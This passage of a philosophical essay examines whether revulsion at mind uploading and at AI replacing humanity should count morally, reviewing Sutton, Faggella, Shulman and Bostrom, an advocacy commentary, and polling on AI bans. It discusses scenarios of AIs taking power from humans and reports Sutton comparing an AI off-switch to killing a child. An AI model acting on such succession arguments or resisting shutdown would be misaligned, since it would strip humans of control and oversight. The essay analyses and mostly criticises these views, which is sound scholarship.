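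Interviewers could question people who recoil from uploading in the same way, taking them through one imagined operation at a time and asking when the feeling began. They might well discover a danger that philosophers have overlooked, but they could not check it as the researchers who studied the nurses could, with a blood test that shows whether a baby was ill. The dangers of uploading would have to be assessed by argument, and the most important ones concern consciousness and survival, where the arguments are least settled.

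Disgust can also direct attention to the wrong place. The son was revolted when he saw the tissue go up the tube, but not by the clause in his mother's contract that lets the company make backups and use them to improve its services, though that clause may be the worst thing that happened to her that day. People guided only by revulsion would spend a long time on the surgery and might never read the contract.

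Allman and Woodward advise people who can't find a reason for an aversion to look harder before dropping it. This is sensible, but the search needs a limit, because anyone who looks long enough at a new technology will find something wrong with it. The son could set one by deciding beforehand what would reassure him. He might ask who controls the computer, whether anyone else can copy his mother, and whether she can have herself switched off. If the answers are good and he still recoils, the remaining questions are whether she is conscious and whether she is his mother, and nothing in his life has trained his feelings to answer them.

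## Revulsion at being replaced by AI

The schoolteacher chose her operation, but AI succession would happen to everyone, including people who had never agreed to it. Its defenders therefore need to answer those who recoil from it. They have offered several different arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. He argues in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that succession is inevitable.

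1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how anyone should run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Power will therefore pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. The second outcome is closer to merger than to succession, so even if every step of the argument is right, humans might not be replaced.

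The fourth step fits the history of humans and other apes but fits human politics badly, since the cleverest people seldom rule. The first step shows that a worldwide ban would be hard to agree on, but not that it would be impossible, since rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they all wanted.

Even if Sutton is right that succession can't be prevented, people can have good reason to resist it, just as doctors have good reason to postpone death. Sutton says that succession could turn out well or badly. If so, those who slow it down might also improve it.

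His reasons for not resisting are moral. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. Most parents would not, but they do want the police to be able to stop a grown son who attacks somebody, and they don't let a four-year-old run the household just because he may one day be good at it. The comparison supports treating AIs decently if they can be harmed, but it gives no reason to put them in charge.

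Sutton told Patel that people can regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified. He calls this a choice, but wonders how something people feel so strongly about could be one. Patel answers that kinship would not settle the matter, since nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our grandchildren. This is a good answer, because someone who came to see AIs as family might stop finding them alien but would still have to ask what they were going to do.

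Sutton also thinks that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replies that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too. Near the end, Sutton says that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and calls this very important. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. He can consistently predict that power will pass to AIs whether or not people agree, and hope that people will agree. But if people don't, his principle supports those who resist. He has not become noticeably more cautious since. In the talk *The future of AI* (February 2026), he again called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe.

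### Faggella and the torch

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the New York symposium on replacing humanity. He thinks only some powerful AIs would be acceptable successors. His podcast series *Worthy Successor*, which includes the episode *Joscha Bach*, is about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". According to Vox, he told the symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks we should let an AI carry the flame further if it could do so and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine. He mocked the idea of tying our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

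Faggella's argument is more demanding than Sutton's. An AI would not be a worthy successor merely because it outcompeted humans; it would also have to be conscious. Since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, a person who accepted this standard ought to oppose handing the world to any AI that could be built soon. That person would also have to worry that the people who most wanted a successor would be the ones deciding whether it was worthy.

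Vox's reporter objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This objection works against anyone who appeals to the universe's point of view, as Williams also saw. But Faggella doesn't need to appeal to it. If an AI's life were full of joy, that joy would be valuable to the AI, and he could ask why it should count for less than ours.

### What Shulman and Bostrom propose

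*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the most careful version of the argument from joy. It starts from the utility monster, a being that the philosopher Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gets so much more happiness out of everything than we do that a theory which tells us to maximise happiness seems to require sacrificing ourselves to it. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could build something similar, which they prefer to call a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

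They list nine ways in which digital minds might do this. Some concern efficiency. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one. Others concern pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of ever having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and an engineer could give a new mind pleasures as strong as those pains.

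*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the list conflates two things. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be one individual who benefits more than any human could, but the first item on the list is only that digital minds could quickly become very numerous. The difference matters to anyone who recoils from the idea, because one individual who consumes vast resources is grotesque, while revulsion at a huge crowd of people who each need a little looks much less respectable. Meeting the needs of such a crowd is a familiar moral problem.

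Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a "simple utilitarian perspective", we ought to give everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful, but they don't endorse this, and they point out that many moral theories reject it. They then compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Measured by total happiness, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be over 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If they made it a million times richer, 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times what humanity has today. They recommend aiming for the split, partly because we might be wrong about morality and partly to avoid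 a fight.

They admit that the hard part is keeping the bargain once humans are vastly outnumbered. One suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They think designing digital minds to consent to our privileges may be more acceptable than designing a child that way, since a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences or other.

Rejecting utilitarianism would not remove the whole problem. Suppose a country pays everyone the same basic income, counts digital minds as citizens, and lets them copy themselves freely. Because digital minds could reproduce in an afternoon, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to stay alive. The country would have reached this result by applying ordinary ideas of fairness, without trying to maximise anything.

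### "Suicidal Compassion"

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, is an advocacy piece. It argues that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity and that the American government should eventually block their influence. It criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, whoever has it. If AIs could be far happier and far more numerous than humans, the theory would favour filling the cosmos with them, even at our expense. The commentary calls this conclusion appalling and rejects the theory.

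The commentary separates utilitarians from a second group of successionists, the accelerationists, who want more intelligence and energy use in the universe and care less about happiness. As evidence that both groups exist in the industry, it cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs will be fitter to survive, and about 10 per cent because AIs will be morally superior. The commentary mentions no survey behind these estimates. It counts the 10 per cent as following utilitarian logic, but someone could think AIs morally superior because they were more honest or less cruel.

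The commentary describes Shulman and Bostrom's compromise as leaving humans "a terrarium". It argues that this compromise reveals what utilitarians really want, and that they would almost certainly pick AIs over humans if they had to choose. This is unfair to Shulman and Bostrom's paper, which mainly recommends avoiding that choice, but it is right about a person who cares only about total happiness. Suppose one plan guarantees human survival and achieves 1 per cent of the possible happiness, while another has an even chance of killing us all and achieves nearly all of it. Such a person would take the second plan without hesitating, and it would not reassure us that he bears humans no ill will.

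The commentary's alternative is Eigenism, under which each individual should weight others' well-being by how closely connected they are to that individual. A mother may care more for her daughter than for a stranger, though the stranger still counts. This is closer to how most people live than utilitarianism is, and it is supposed to let us care about AIs without letting them replace us.

Giving each distant AI less weight than a human does not guarantee that humans will matter more in total. Suppose that a typical human counts fully for us and a distant AI counts for only a millionth as much. Eight quadrillion AIs would then matter as much as all eight billion people now alive, and AIs spread across galaxies are a concern in the commentary itself. An Eigenist could give distant AIs no weight at all, but that would abandon the concern for strangers that was meant to distinguish the view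 from selfishness. He could also cap how much strangers count in total, but he would have to say where the cap is.

The commentary argues that AIs should follow commonsense morality, and it presents Eigenism as a formal version of that morality. But an AI that followed Eigenism would care most about those most closely connected to it. These might be its own copies, in which case it would treat humans as strangers.

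### When being appalled counts as a refutation

Philosophers often reject a theory because of what it implies. If a theory implies that a surgeon should secretly kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others, most people conclude that the theory is wrong. The argument against total utilitarianism works the same way. The theory implies that AIs should replace us, but replacing us would be wrong, so the theory is false.

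The logic is fine, but Viscount Helmsley could have used it in 1912. He was revolted by women who fought for the vote. He could have reasoned that if men and women are moral equals, women should have the vote, and then concluded from his revulsion that they are not equals. That argument has the same form as the one about the surgeon, so the surgeon argument must be good for some other reason.

The argument about killing the patient is good because even someone who feels no horror can understand why the killing is wrong. She had a life to lead, she agreed to nothing, and nobody could safely visit a hospital that worked like this. Helmsley's conclusion would have had no comparable support. An appalling implication refutes a theory when people have grounds for the verdict besides being appalled, and without such grounds the argument only restates their revulsion.

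All moral reasons may eventually rest on judgments that nobody can justify further, such as the judgment that the patient's life is hers, but people have tested some of these judgments more than others. Their judgments about killing the innocent have held up fairly well across many familiar cases, with different victims and motives. Their judgment about a galaxy of blissful machines comes from a single case that nobody has encountered.

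The claim that AIs should replace us also has two parts. One is that a world full of happy AIs would be better than a world full of humans. The other is that it is permissible to kill or dispossess humans to bring that world about. The objection to the surgeon applies directly to the second part but not to the first. A person can accept the first and reject the second, just as a man can think his neighbour's house would do more good as a hospital without thinking he may force her out of it. As Shulman and Bostrom note, theories that limit what we may do for the sake of good results often forbid taking from some people to give to others who would benefit more.

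Another reply is that adding happy beings does not make a world better. On one such view, which Shulman and Bostrom trace to the philosopher Jan Narveson, morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. We would then have no duty to create AIs, however blissful they would be, and should not create them if doing so would hurt those already here. But a strict version of this view also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, which most people find hard to believe. Weaker versions give existing people more weight but still give some to others.

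One argument in the AI Frontiers commentary holds whether or not utilitarianism is correct. A small group should not gamble with everyone's lives on a theory that most people reject, because the people at risk are entitled to a say. This argument supports rules about what companies may do, but it gives much weaker support to excluding employees for their philosophy, which the commentary comes close to recommending. Someone can believe that a world of AIs would be better and still refuse to break a safety rule.

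### Changing one thing at a time

Someone who recoils from AI succession could be reacting to several things at once. We can separate them by assuming that the AIs are conscious, happy and decent to each other, which removes the fear of a world without conscious beings, and then varying how they come to replace humans. The table lists possible objections in its columns, and each row shows which of them still apply.

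| Case | Killing | Power taken without consent | Humanity ends | Successors are machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs painlessly kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People freely stop having children and leave the world to AIs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An incurable disease wipes out humanity and AIs carry on | No | No | Yes, but not because of AIs | Yes |
| AIs take over and humans live on as a small minority | No | Yes | No | Yes |
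| Engineered animals painlessly kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first case is the easiest to condemn. According to the essay that Slashdot quotes, Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." But nobody thinks murder is wrong because the victim's DNA is sacred, and the people in this case would lose their lives whether or not theirs was.

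In the last case, the killers are octopuses that engineers have bred to be cleverer than we are. Every serious objection to the first case applies here too. A person who is just as appalled by the octopuses was not mainly objecting to machines. That person may even find the octopuses more disgusting than the AIs because they are wet and have suckers, though they have done nothing worse. If the octopuses were descended from us, the objection about humanity ending would also weaken, but that would change a second feature of the case.

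If people freely stop having children and AIs take their place, nobody kills or conquers anyone, and children who are never conceived have no complaint. The remaining reactions are sadness that humanity has ended and perhaps revulsion at its successors. We can separate the two by comparing this case with one in which people stop having children and nothing replaces them. Some people would even prefer that. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no creatures like us in future, from people who want posthumans to take our place. Someone who finds the empty world sadder is grieving for humanity, and might be glad that AIs will still read its books. Anyone who finds it less bad objects to the AIs themselves and should be able to say why, given that the AIs are happy and have hurt no one.

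It is a large assumption that people would choose freely. If AIs did every job and owned most of the land, couples might decide against having children because they could not see what the children would do. Each couple would have made its own decision without wanting the combined result. That is closer to having power taken away than the table suggests, and it is probably how a peaceful succession would go wrong.

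In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider something like the third case. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought us close to extinction, they think it might be useful to plan for a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on. A person can agree with this and still oppose every successionist, because these AIs would inherit from humanity without replacing anyone. If someone would still want the last human to switch the AIs off before she died, none of the other objections explains that dislike of machines.

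The fourth case is Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, except that people have not consented to it. Humans are safe and rich, but they no longer decide anything that matters to the AIs. Sutton told Patel that most people already have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the state. He is right, but this is a fault in the present system and a strange reason to make their lack of influence permanent. Citizens have sometimes removed bad governments. But a minority that owned a ten-thousandth of the world's resources, and depended on minds it could neither understand nor outvote, would have to hope that its rulers stayed kind. The objection would be much weaker if people had agreed to the arrangement beforehand and had some way of enforcing it.

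There is a little evidence about which of these things matters most to people, though it doesn't concern AI. Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes a study that compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. A large majority saw a bigger difference in badness between the first two than between the second and third. Counting the dead would give the same answer, so most participants seem to have given little extra weight to the end of the species. The researchers also found that this judgment was not very stable. If people think about AI in the same way, much of what they find terrible in succession is the killing, which a peaceful succession would not involve.

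Philosophers might answer differently. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited them to take a survey whose questions include whether it matters if extinction is fully voluntary or if a new species of humans replaces us.

### What people want banned

Pollsters have asked people about banning advanced AI far more often than about being replaced by it. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 69 per cent of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

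*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a later wave of 1,099 adults, from November and December 2024, in which 66 per cent of those who gave an opinion supported a ban on sentient AI. The same report puts the 2023 figure at 62 per cent, so the 2024 result is not evidence of a fall from 69 per cent. Support has been around three fifths to two thirds, and the data don't show whether it is rising or falling. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the team ran another wave in 2025.

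Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where psychologists recruit many of their participants, and only 57 per cent supported the ban. The Prolific sample was better educated, more liberal and less religious, and had much more experience of AI, but these differences did not reliably explain the gap. Experiments that recruit there may therefore make the public seem more relaxed about artificial minds than it is. Similarly, 59 per cent of Americans opposed uploading in 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, whereas the volunteers who read about Laakasuo's scientist mildly approved of it.

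These majorities don't measure the general horror Kass describes, because people support bans for many reasons. Most people who want asbestos banned do not find it revolting, and many who are disgusted by the thought of eating insects would not want the practice banned. People who want to ban sentient AI so that no machine ever suffers are moved by sympathy, not disgust.

The surveys point mostly to fear and distrust. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), support for bans correlated with seeing AI as a threat to oneself, the country and future generations. Pauketat reports that trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems also predicts support for regulation, including bans. The 2023 study didn't measure disgust, so it can't rule disgust out. But its respondents supported bans on sentient AI (70 per cent), AI-enhanced humans (71 per cent) and robot-human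 hybrids (72 per cent) in nearly equal numbers. If revulsion at mixed bodies were the main cause, noticeably more people should have supported banning hybrids than banning sentient AI, which need not have a body.

A newer poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. On expert-level AI, which the poll treats as less powerful, 40 per cent wanted development halted until such systems are proven safe and controllable, and 17 per cent thought nobody should ever develop them.

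We can learn more about people's reasons from that split than from the total. Disgust at AI should persist even after AI is proven safe, as disgust at the sterilised cockroach does. Those who would accept expert-level AI once it was shown to be safe are responding as frightened or prudent people would. The 17 per cent who said "never" might include people who are revolted, but also people who think that no proof could be good enough, or that nobody should take away everyone's work.

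The institute's poll also comes closest to asking about succession. Respondents rated reasons for not developing advanced AI, and the institute's summary lists "replacement" and "extinction" as the top ones. But "replacement" could mean machines taking people's jobs or taking over the planet, and a high rating does not show how a respondent feels about either. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* has the same limitation. It found that 69 per cent of 1,509 American adults were concerned in the summer of 2025, including 28 per cent who were only somewhat concerned, but domination is only one thing people might dread about succession.

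None of these polls asked people whether they would mind humanity being replaced by a happy AI civilisation that had harmed nobody. The answers would show whether Vox's reporter was right that the average person would find the successionists repugnant. If so, it would also be worth knowing how many people changed their minds when told that the AIs had killed no one, and how many were still appalled when the successors were octopuses instead of AIs.

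## How much weight repugnance should have

If pollsters someday asked people directly about a peaceful AI succession and found that most were repelled, we would still have to decide how much that reaction should affect our judgment. Philosophers call this the reaction's normative weight. Writers on repugnance have given, or come close to giving, five answers about how much weight it has.

- It has none. Kelly says this of disgust, and May comes close to it.
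- It is a prompt to look for reasons, and has no authority of its own if the search fails. Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, defended this view in 2009, and Midgley holds something similar.
- It is some evidence that a practice is wrong. The conservative philosopher John Kekes thinks so, and Fischer agrees where a community's disgust has a good record.
- It shifts the burden of proof to whoever would allow the practice, as Kass claims.
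- It is a harm in itself, because people would suffer in a world that revolted them even if nothing else were wrong with it. The English judge Patrick Devlin came near this view in 1959, although the harm that worried him was to society.

### Ignoring the feeling or questioning it

May compares appealing to disgust with appealing to a mood. A bad mood may lead someone to judge Jones a little more harshly, but if he would think Jones a jerk in any mood, he can't offer the mood as evidence about Jones. This is a good reason to ignore nausea, but not every kind of repugnance, because May objects to disgust and not to every moral belief that people can't fully explain. The schoolteacher's son could accept this and still trust his horror at what he takes to be his mother's death.

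Peter Singer would go further and reject moral intuitions altogether, on the grounds that they evolved to suit life in small groups. Roache and Clarke think this is too strong, because people may be unable to form any moral belief without relying on some intuition. They cite a story by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a woman wakes up to find that music lovers have connected a famous violinist's circulation to her kidneys. He will die unless she stays attached to him for nine months. Thomson expects readers to find it outrageous that the woman should have a duty to stay attached, and uses that reaction against the claim that a fetus's right to life outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in her body. Anyone who rejects all moral intuitions has to give up this argument and many others like it.

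Roache and Clarke would replace Kass's slogan with "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance". They suggest being wary of an intuition that is inconsistent, hard to put into words, or in conflict with a person's more basic beliefs. Kekes adds that intuitions are less reliable outside everyday situations. Unease about enhancement seems to have several of these features.

Roache and Clarke also suspect two biases. People judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, as *Brave New World* does. Their Google search for the phrase in June 2007 returned about 21 million results, whereas few people had heard of the World Transhumanist Association's picture of enhanced and unenhanced people living in harmony. People also tend to think an outcome is more likely the more they dislike it. Together these biases could make a frightening future seem probable to people who know nothing about its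 probability. But Roache and Clarke infer this from general research on judgment and did not test it on attitudes to enhancement.

Conservatives can object that asking for reasons does damage. In *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, Yuval Levin describes taboos as guarding the borders of the human, and says that people generally leave the reasons for them unstated. In a passage that Roache and Clarke quote, he argues that a taboo loses its authority once people start adding up its pros and cons. He has a point, because a man who calmly weighs the case for selling his daughter has already gone wrong. But this doesn't tell us which taboos to protect from questions, and people's reluctance to ask also helped preserve the taboo on interracial marriage. Levin himself concludes that conservatives in a democracy must argue. Their opponents could help them. In *Enhancing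 Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu complain that supporters of enhancement often dismiss conservative values, and they try to make those values easier to understand.

### What one feeling is worth

Someone who finds no reasons to support their repugnance can still give it a little weight if they treat it as evidence, but must discard it if they treat it only as a prompt to look for reasons. How much weight it should have depends on how often grave wrongs provoke revulsion, compared with how often harmless novelties do.

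The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new practices are gravely wrong and the other 900 are harmless. If 80 per cent of the wrong practices and 60 per cent of the harmless ones revolt people, they will recoil from 80 wrong practices and 540 harmless ones. A practice that revolts them then has an 80 in 620 chance of being gravely wrong, or about 13 per cent, which is only slightly higher than the 10 per cent chance for any new practice. If only 20 per cent of the harmless practices revolt people, the 540 falls to 180 and the chance rises to 80 in 260, or about 31 per cent.

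The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that the practice is wrong start at 1 to 9, and revulsion multiplies them by the rate at which wrong practices provoke it divided by the rate at which harmless ones do. That ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, when revulsion at harmless things is common, and 80/20, or 4, when it is rarer. At a ratio of 1, revulsion has no weight as evidence. It makes the practice more likely wrong than not only if the ratio exceeds 9, so fewer than about 9 per cent of harmless novelties could provoke it.

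Anyone who counts revulsion as evidence of wrongness must also count its absence as evidence of harmlessness. If the ratio is 4, a practice that revolts nobody is only about 3 per cent likely to be gravely wrong. Few defenders of repugnance would find that reassuring. Leaded petrol, for example, poisoned children for decades without revolting drivers.

The feeling also has to add something we didn't already know. If the son already puts the chance that uploading is wrong at 10 per cent because he thinks it may kill people, and his horror comes from the same thought, the horror gives him no reason to raise the figure.

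### A million people and one cause

Suppose the odds that a practice is wrong start at 1 to 9, and each person's independent revulsion multiplies them by 4. If two people recoil, the odds rise to 16 to 9, which is a 64 per cent chance that the practice is wrong. If ten recoil, it is almost certainly wrong. But the horror of a million people may not settle the matter, because their reactions may not be independent.

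Each additional person's disgust strengthens the evidence that a practice is wrong only if that reaction is more likely when the practice is wrong than when it is harmless, given the reactions we already know about. Suppose a million people recoil from brain implants because they have all seen the same film. Once we know that the film put off the first viewer, we should expect it to put off the others whether or not implants are wrong, so their reactions barely change the odds. They still add a little evidence, because they rule out the possibility that the first viewer was ill or unusually squeamish.

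When people feel repugnance because they share an evolved reflex, their agreement amounts to one piece of evidence, so widespread repugnance is weaker evidence than Kass assumes. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it for different reasons. If a neurologist recoils from an uploaded mind because of what she has learned about brains, and a probation officer recoils because of what he has seen people do to those in their power, their reactions are closer to two independent pieces of evidence.

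### Who has to prove what

The best argument for Kass's burden of proof is practical. Enthusiasts can build a technology faster than critics can work out what is wrong with it, and the rule gives critics time without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. But when a mistake would be permanent and waiting would do little harm, people should wait even if nobody feels revulsion. The stakes then justify the delay, as they do in the calculation about false alarms, and revulsion matters only insofar as it is evidence of danger.

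Roache and Clarke put the burden of justification on people who want to ban enhancement. Western societies expect the state to leave mentally sound adults alone unless it has a compelling reason to intervene, usually to prevent serious harm to others. On this view, a ban is the radical proposal. Governments and sporting bodies already restrict some enhancements, such as Ritalin for healthy people and performance-enhancing drugs for athletes, out of concern for health or fairness. Roache and Clarke knew of no enhancement that had been restricted to protect human nature. They expected repugnance to fade as enhancements became available, and warned that bioconservatives who refused to argue their case might end up like the Amish, an isolated minority with little influence.

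This presumption of liberty is convincing when a woman wants an implant in her own head. When a company wants to build machines that could take power from everybody, it favours those who object, because people who impose a risk on others normally have to justify it. The burden of justification depends on who would bear the risk, and we can work that out without considering who feels disgust.

### The suffering of people who are revolted

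If the schoolteacher's son feels ill whenever she visits, his suffering matters even if his feeling is a mistake. The number of people who suffer also matters. If a million people feel revulsion because of the same film, their reactions are little more evidence that something is wrong than one person's would be, but each person's suffering still counts.

In *The Enforcement of Morals*, Devlin (1959) responded to the Wolfenden Report, which had recommended that Parliament stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together, so the law may defend them as it defends the government against treason. His test was the unanimous verdict, after discussion, of an imagined jury of twelve people drawn at random, not just a majority's dislike. He considered disgust that was deeply felt "and not manufactured" a good sign that a practice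 had reached the limits of toleration, but he also required a deliberate judgment that the practice would injure society.

Devlin's conditions are much harder to meet than Kass's. In 2023, 59 per cent of Americans opposed uploading. If we drew twelve-person juries from that population, only about one in 560 would unanimously oppose it before any discussion. Devlin also said the law should be slow to act on new moral questions, because the next generation might not share the indignation. Even though he thought there was "a general abhorrence" of homosexuality, he left open whether the feeling was intense enough to justify stamping homosexuality out.

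Critics doubted that the law had a single morality to defend. *The Crime-Makers*, a 1963 *Spectator* article, said that dozens of moralities were current in the country and asked which one Devlin meant. It added that adultery probably did more damage to the family than any other sexual irregularity, though few Western societies had tried to make it a crime. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Devlin's best-known opponent, also rejected the appeal to distress. He argued that if the law protected people from the distress of merely knowing what others do, they would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded. *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* (Lacey, 2022) reports that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won outright, but that well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate preferred Devlin.

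Hart's argument is persuasive about private conduct. The son may ask his mother not to sit in his armchair, but his distress at knowing that she exists gives him no claim to forbid uploading. The argument is weaker against people who would have to live under AI rule, though they would have better complaints than disgust. Anyone who adds up the suffering must also count the mother's, since it hurts to have a son who can't bear to be in the same room. If the son's distress would fade over a few years, it is a reason to introduce uploading gradually, but not to ban it forever.

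### Four tests

Nobody knows how often harmless new things disgust people, so we have to look for signs that people feel a particular repugnance toward wrongs but not toward harmless novelties. Four questions help us find those signs.

1. Does the feeling respond to morally relevant features? It should grow or shrink when a story changes the amount of harm, whether anyone consented, or whether the patient survives. If it changes only with the amount of blood, it is a poor guide.
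2. Does it survive familiarity? The test is fair only if people can see how the practice turned out for those affected, because people also get used to cruelty. Disgust can pass this test and even grow. Devlin observed that almost everyone was disgusted by cruelty to animals, though not long before nobody had thought much about it.
3. Does it persist when known biases are removed? Researchers could take the gore out of a story, or have people read a hopeful account of a future alongside a frightening one.
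4. Can at least part of it be stated as a reason? The reason should carry some weight with people who don't share the feeling, or it may only be the feeling in other words.

Reasons could support a repugnance so well that nobody needed the feeling any longer, as with repugnance at murder. A repugnance that passed every test except the test of reasons would be the most interesting result, because it would be a reliable warning that nobody could yet explain. Kass's claim about wisdom beyond reason depends on such cases, and no one has yet shown that repugnance at any of the four futures is one.

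### An implant, two uploads and a succession

The table gives the state of the evidence for four cases.

| Case | Responds to relevant features | Survives familiarity | Persists without biases | Reason available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant that improves a healthy memory | Partly, if the purpose matters morally | Probably not | Untested | Yes, but about pressure and control |
| Gradual upload | Not shown | No real cases | Partly tested | Yes, that the patient may have died |
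| Copy that destroys the original | Untested | No real cases | Untested | Yes, and a strong one |
| AI succession | Untested | No real cases | Untested | Yes if forced, disputed if voluntary |

People accept brain implants more readily as treatment than as enhancement. A defender of repugnance such as Sandel would say that they are responding to a relevant difference, because healing respects what a person has been given. A critic could reply, like many supporters of enhancement whom Roache and Clarke describe, that it is inconsistent to accept a technology for treatment but reject it for improvement. Both might accept that people are partly responding to expected benefit, as the survey by Eriksson and colleagues suggests.

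Familiarity would probably weaken the objection to a memory implant. Roache and Clarke note that people increasingly choose cosmetic surgery they don't medically need, although a facelift is only loosely comparable to a device in the brain. The best reasons against the implant are that employers might press their staff to get one and that the manufacturer might be able to read data from it. Both concern the terms on which companies sell the implant, and laws could address both. Revulsion at the implant itself deserves very little weight.

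What matters most in a gradual upload is whether the patient survives as a conscious person, and no experiment has varied what participants believe about that. Some people condemn the scientist in Laakasuo and colleagues' story even though it leaves out the open skull, so gore can't be the whole explanation. The data give some support to both sides. A critic of repugnance would point out that the people most disgusted by sex condemn the scientist most, while a defender would point to the believers in an afterlife, who may be responding to a real doubt about where the scientist has gone.

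Familiarity with uploads would not settle the disagreement about whether the patient survives, since an upload would sound just as cheerful if the patient had died. Disgust is a good reason to ask the question, but it provides hardly any evidence about the answer.

The reason to object is much clearer when making the copy destroys the original. If a scan left the schoolteacher alive in her chair, she would not seem to have moved into the program that has her memories, and it is hard to see why destroying her brain during the scan should change that. A defender of repugnance would say that people who recoil from the procedure have recognized this. A critic who accepts pattern identity would say that she survives in the program and that those people are merely attached to her old body.

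Researchers could test what people are reacting to by comparing this scan with one that leaves her alive. If the horror is about her death, most of it should vanish. The Americans in Eriksson and colleagues' survey disliked the idea of an AI version of oneself that talks to others after one's death, though making one need not kill anybody. This is weak evidence that some horror would remain, since an imitation that talks to the bereaved differs from a scanned brain. Whatever the test showed, a person who finds the argument about the chair convincing should refuse the scan regardless of her feelings, and one who rejects the argument would need more than a feeling of horror to change her mind.

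Revulsion at AI succession might be a response to killing, to the loss of power, to the end of humanity, or to machines as such. Nobody has run an experiment that varies these one at a time. A defender of the revulsion would predict that it weakens sharply when no one is killed or coerced, while a critic would predict that much of it remains as long as the successors are machines. The bias that Roache and Clarke describe is probably stronger here than for enhancement, because films about murderous robots are far better known than any story in which people willingly leave the world to kind ones. Using chatbots doesn't show people what it would be like to be governed by them, and if the transfer of power were permanent, people could not act on what they later learned.

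A forced succession is wrong for reasons that anyone can state, so repugnance adds little. The hard case is one in which people freely leave the world to happy AIs. A defender of repugnance would follow Williams and say that loyalty to humanity is a reason in its own right. A critic would say that "they're not us" only repeats the feeling. If the critic is right, the feeling is all that remains of the objection, and it comes from people who have no experience of such a world and have mostly seen the same films about it. That would justify looking harder for what might be lost and raising the estimate of wrongness by a point or two at most.
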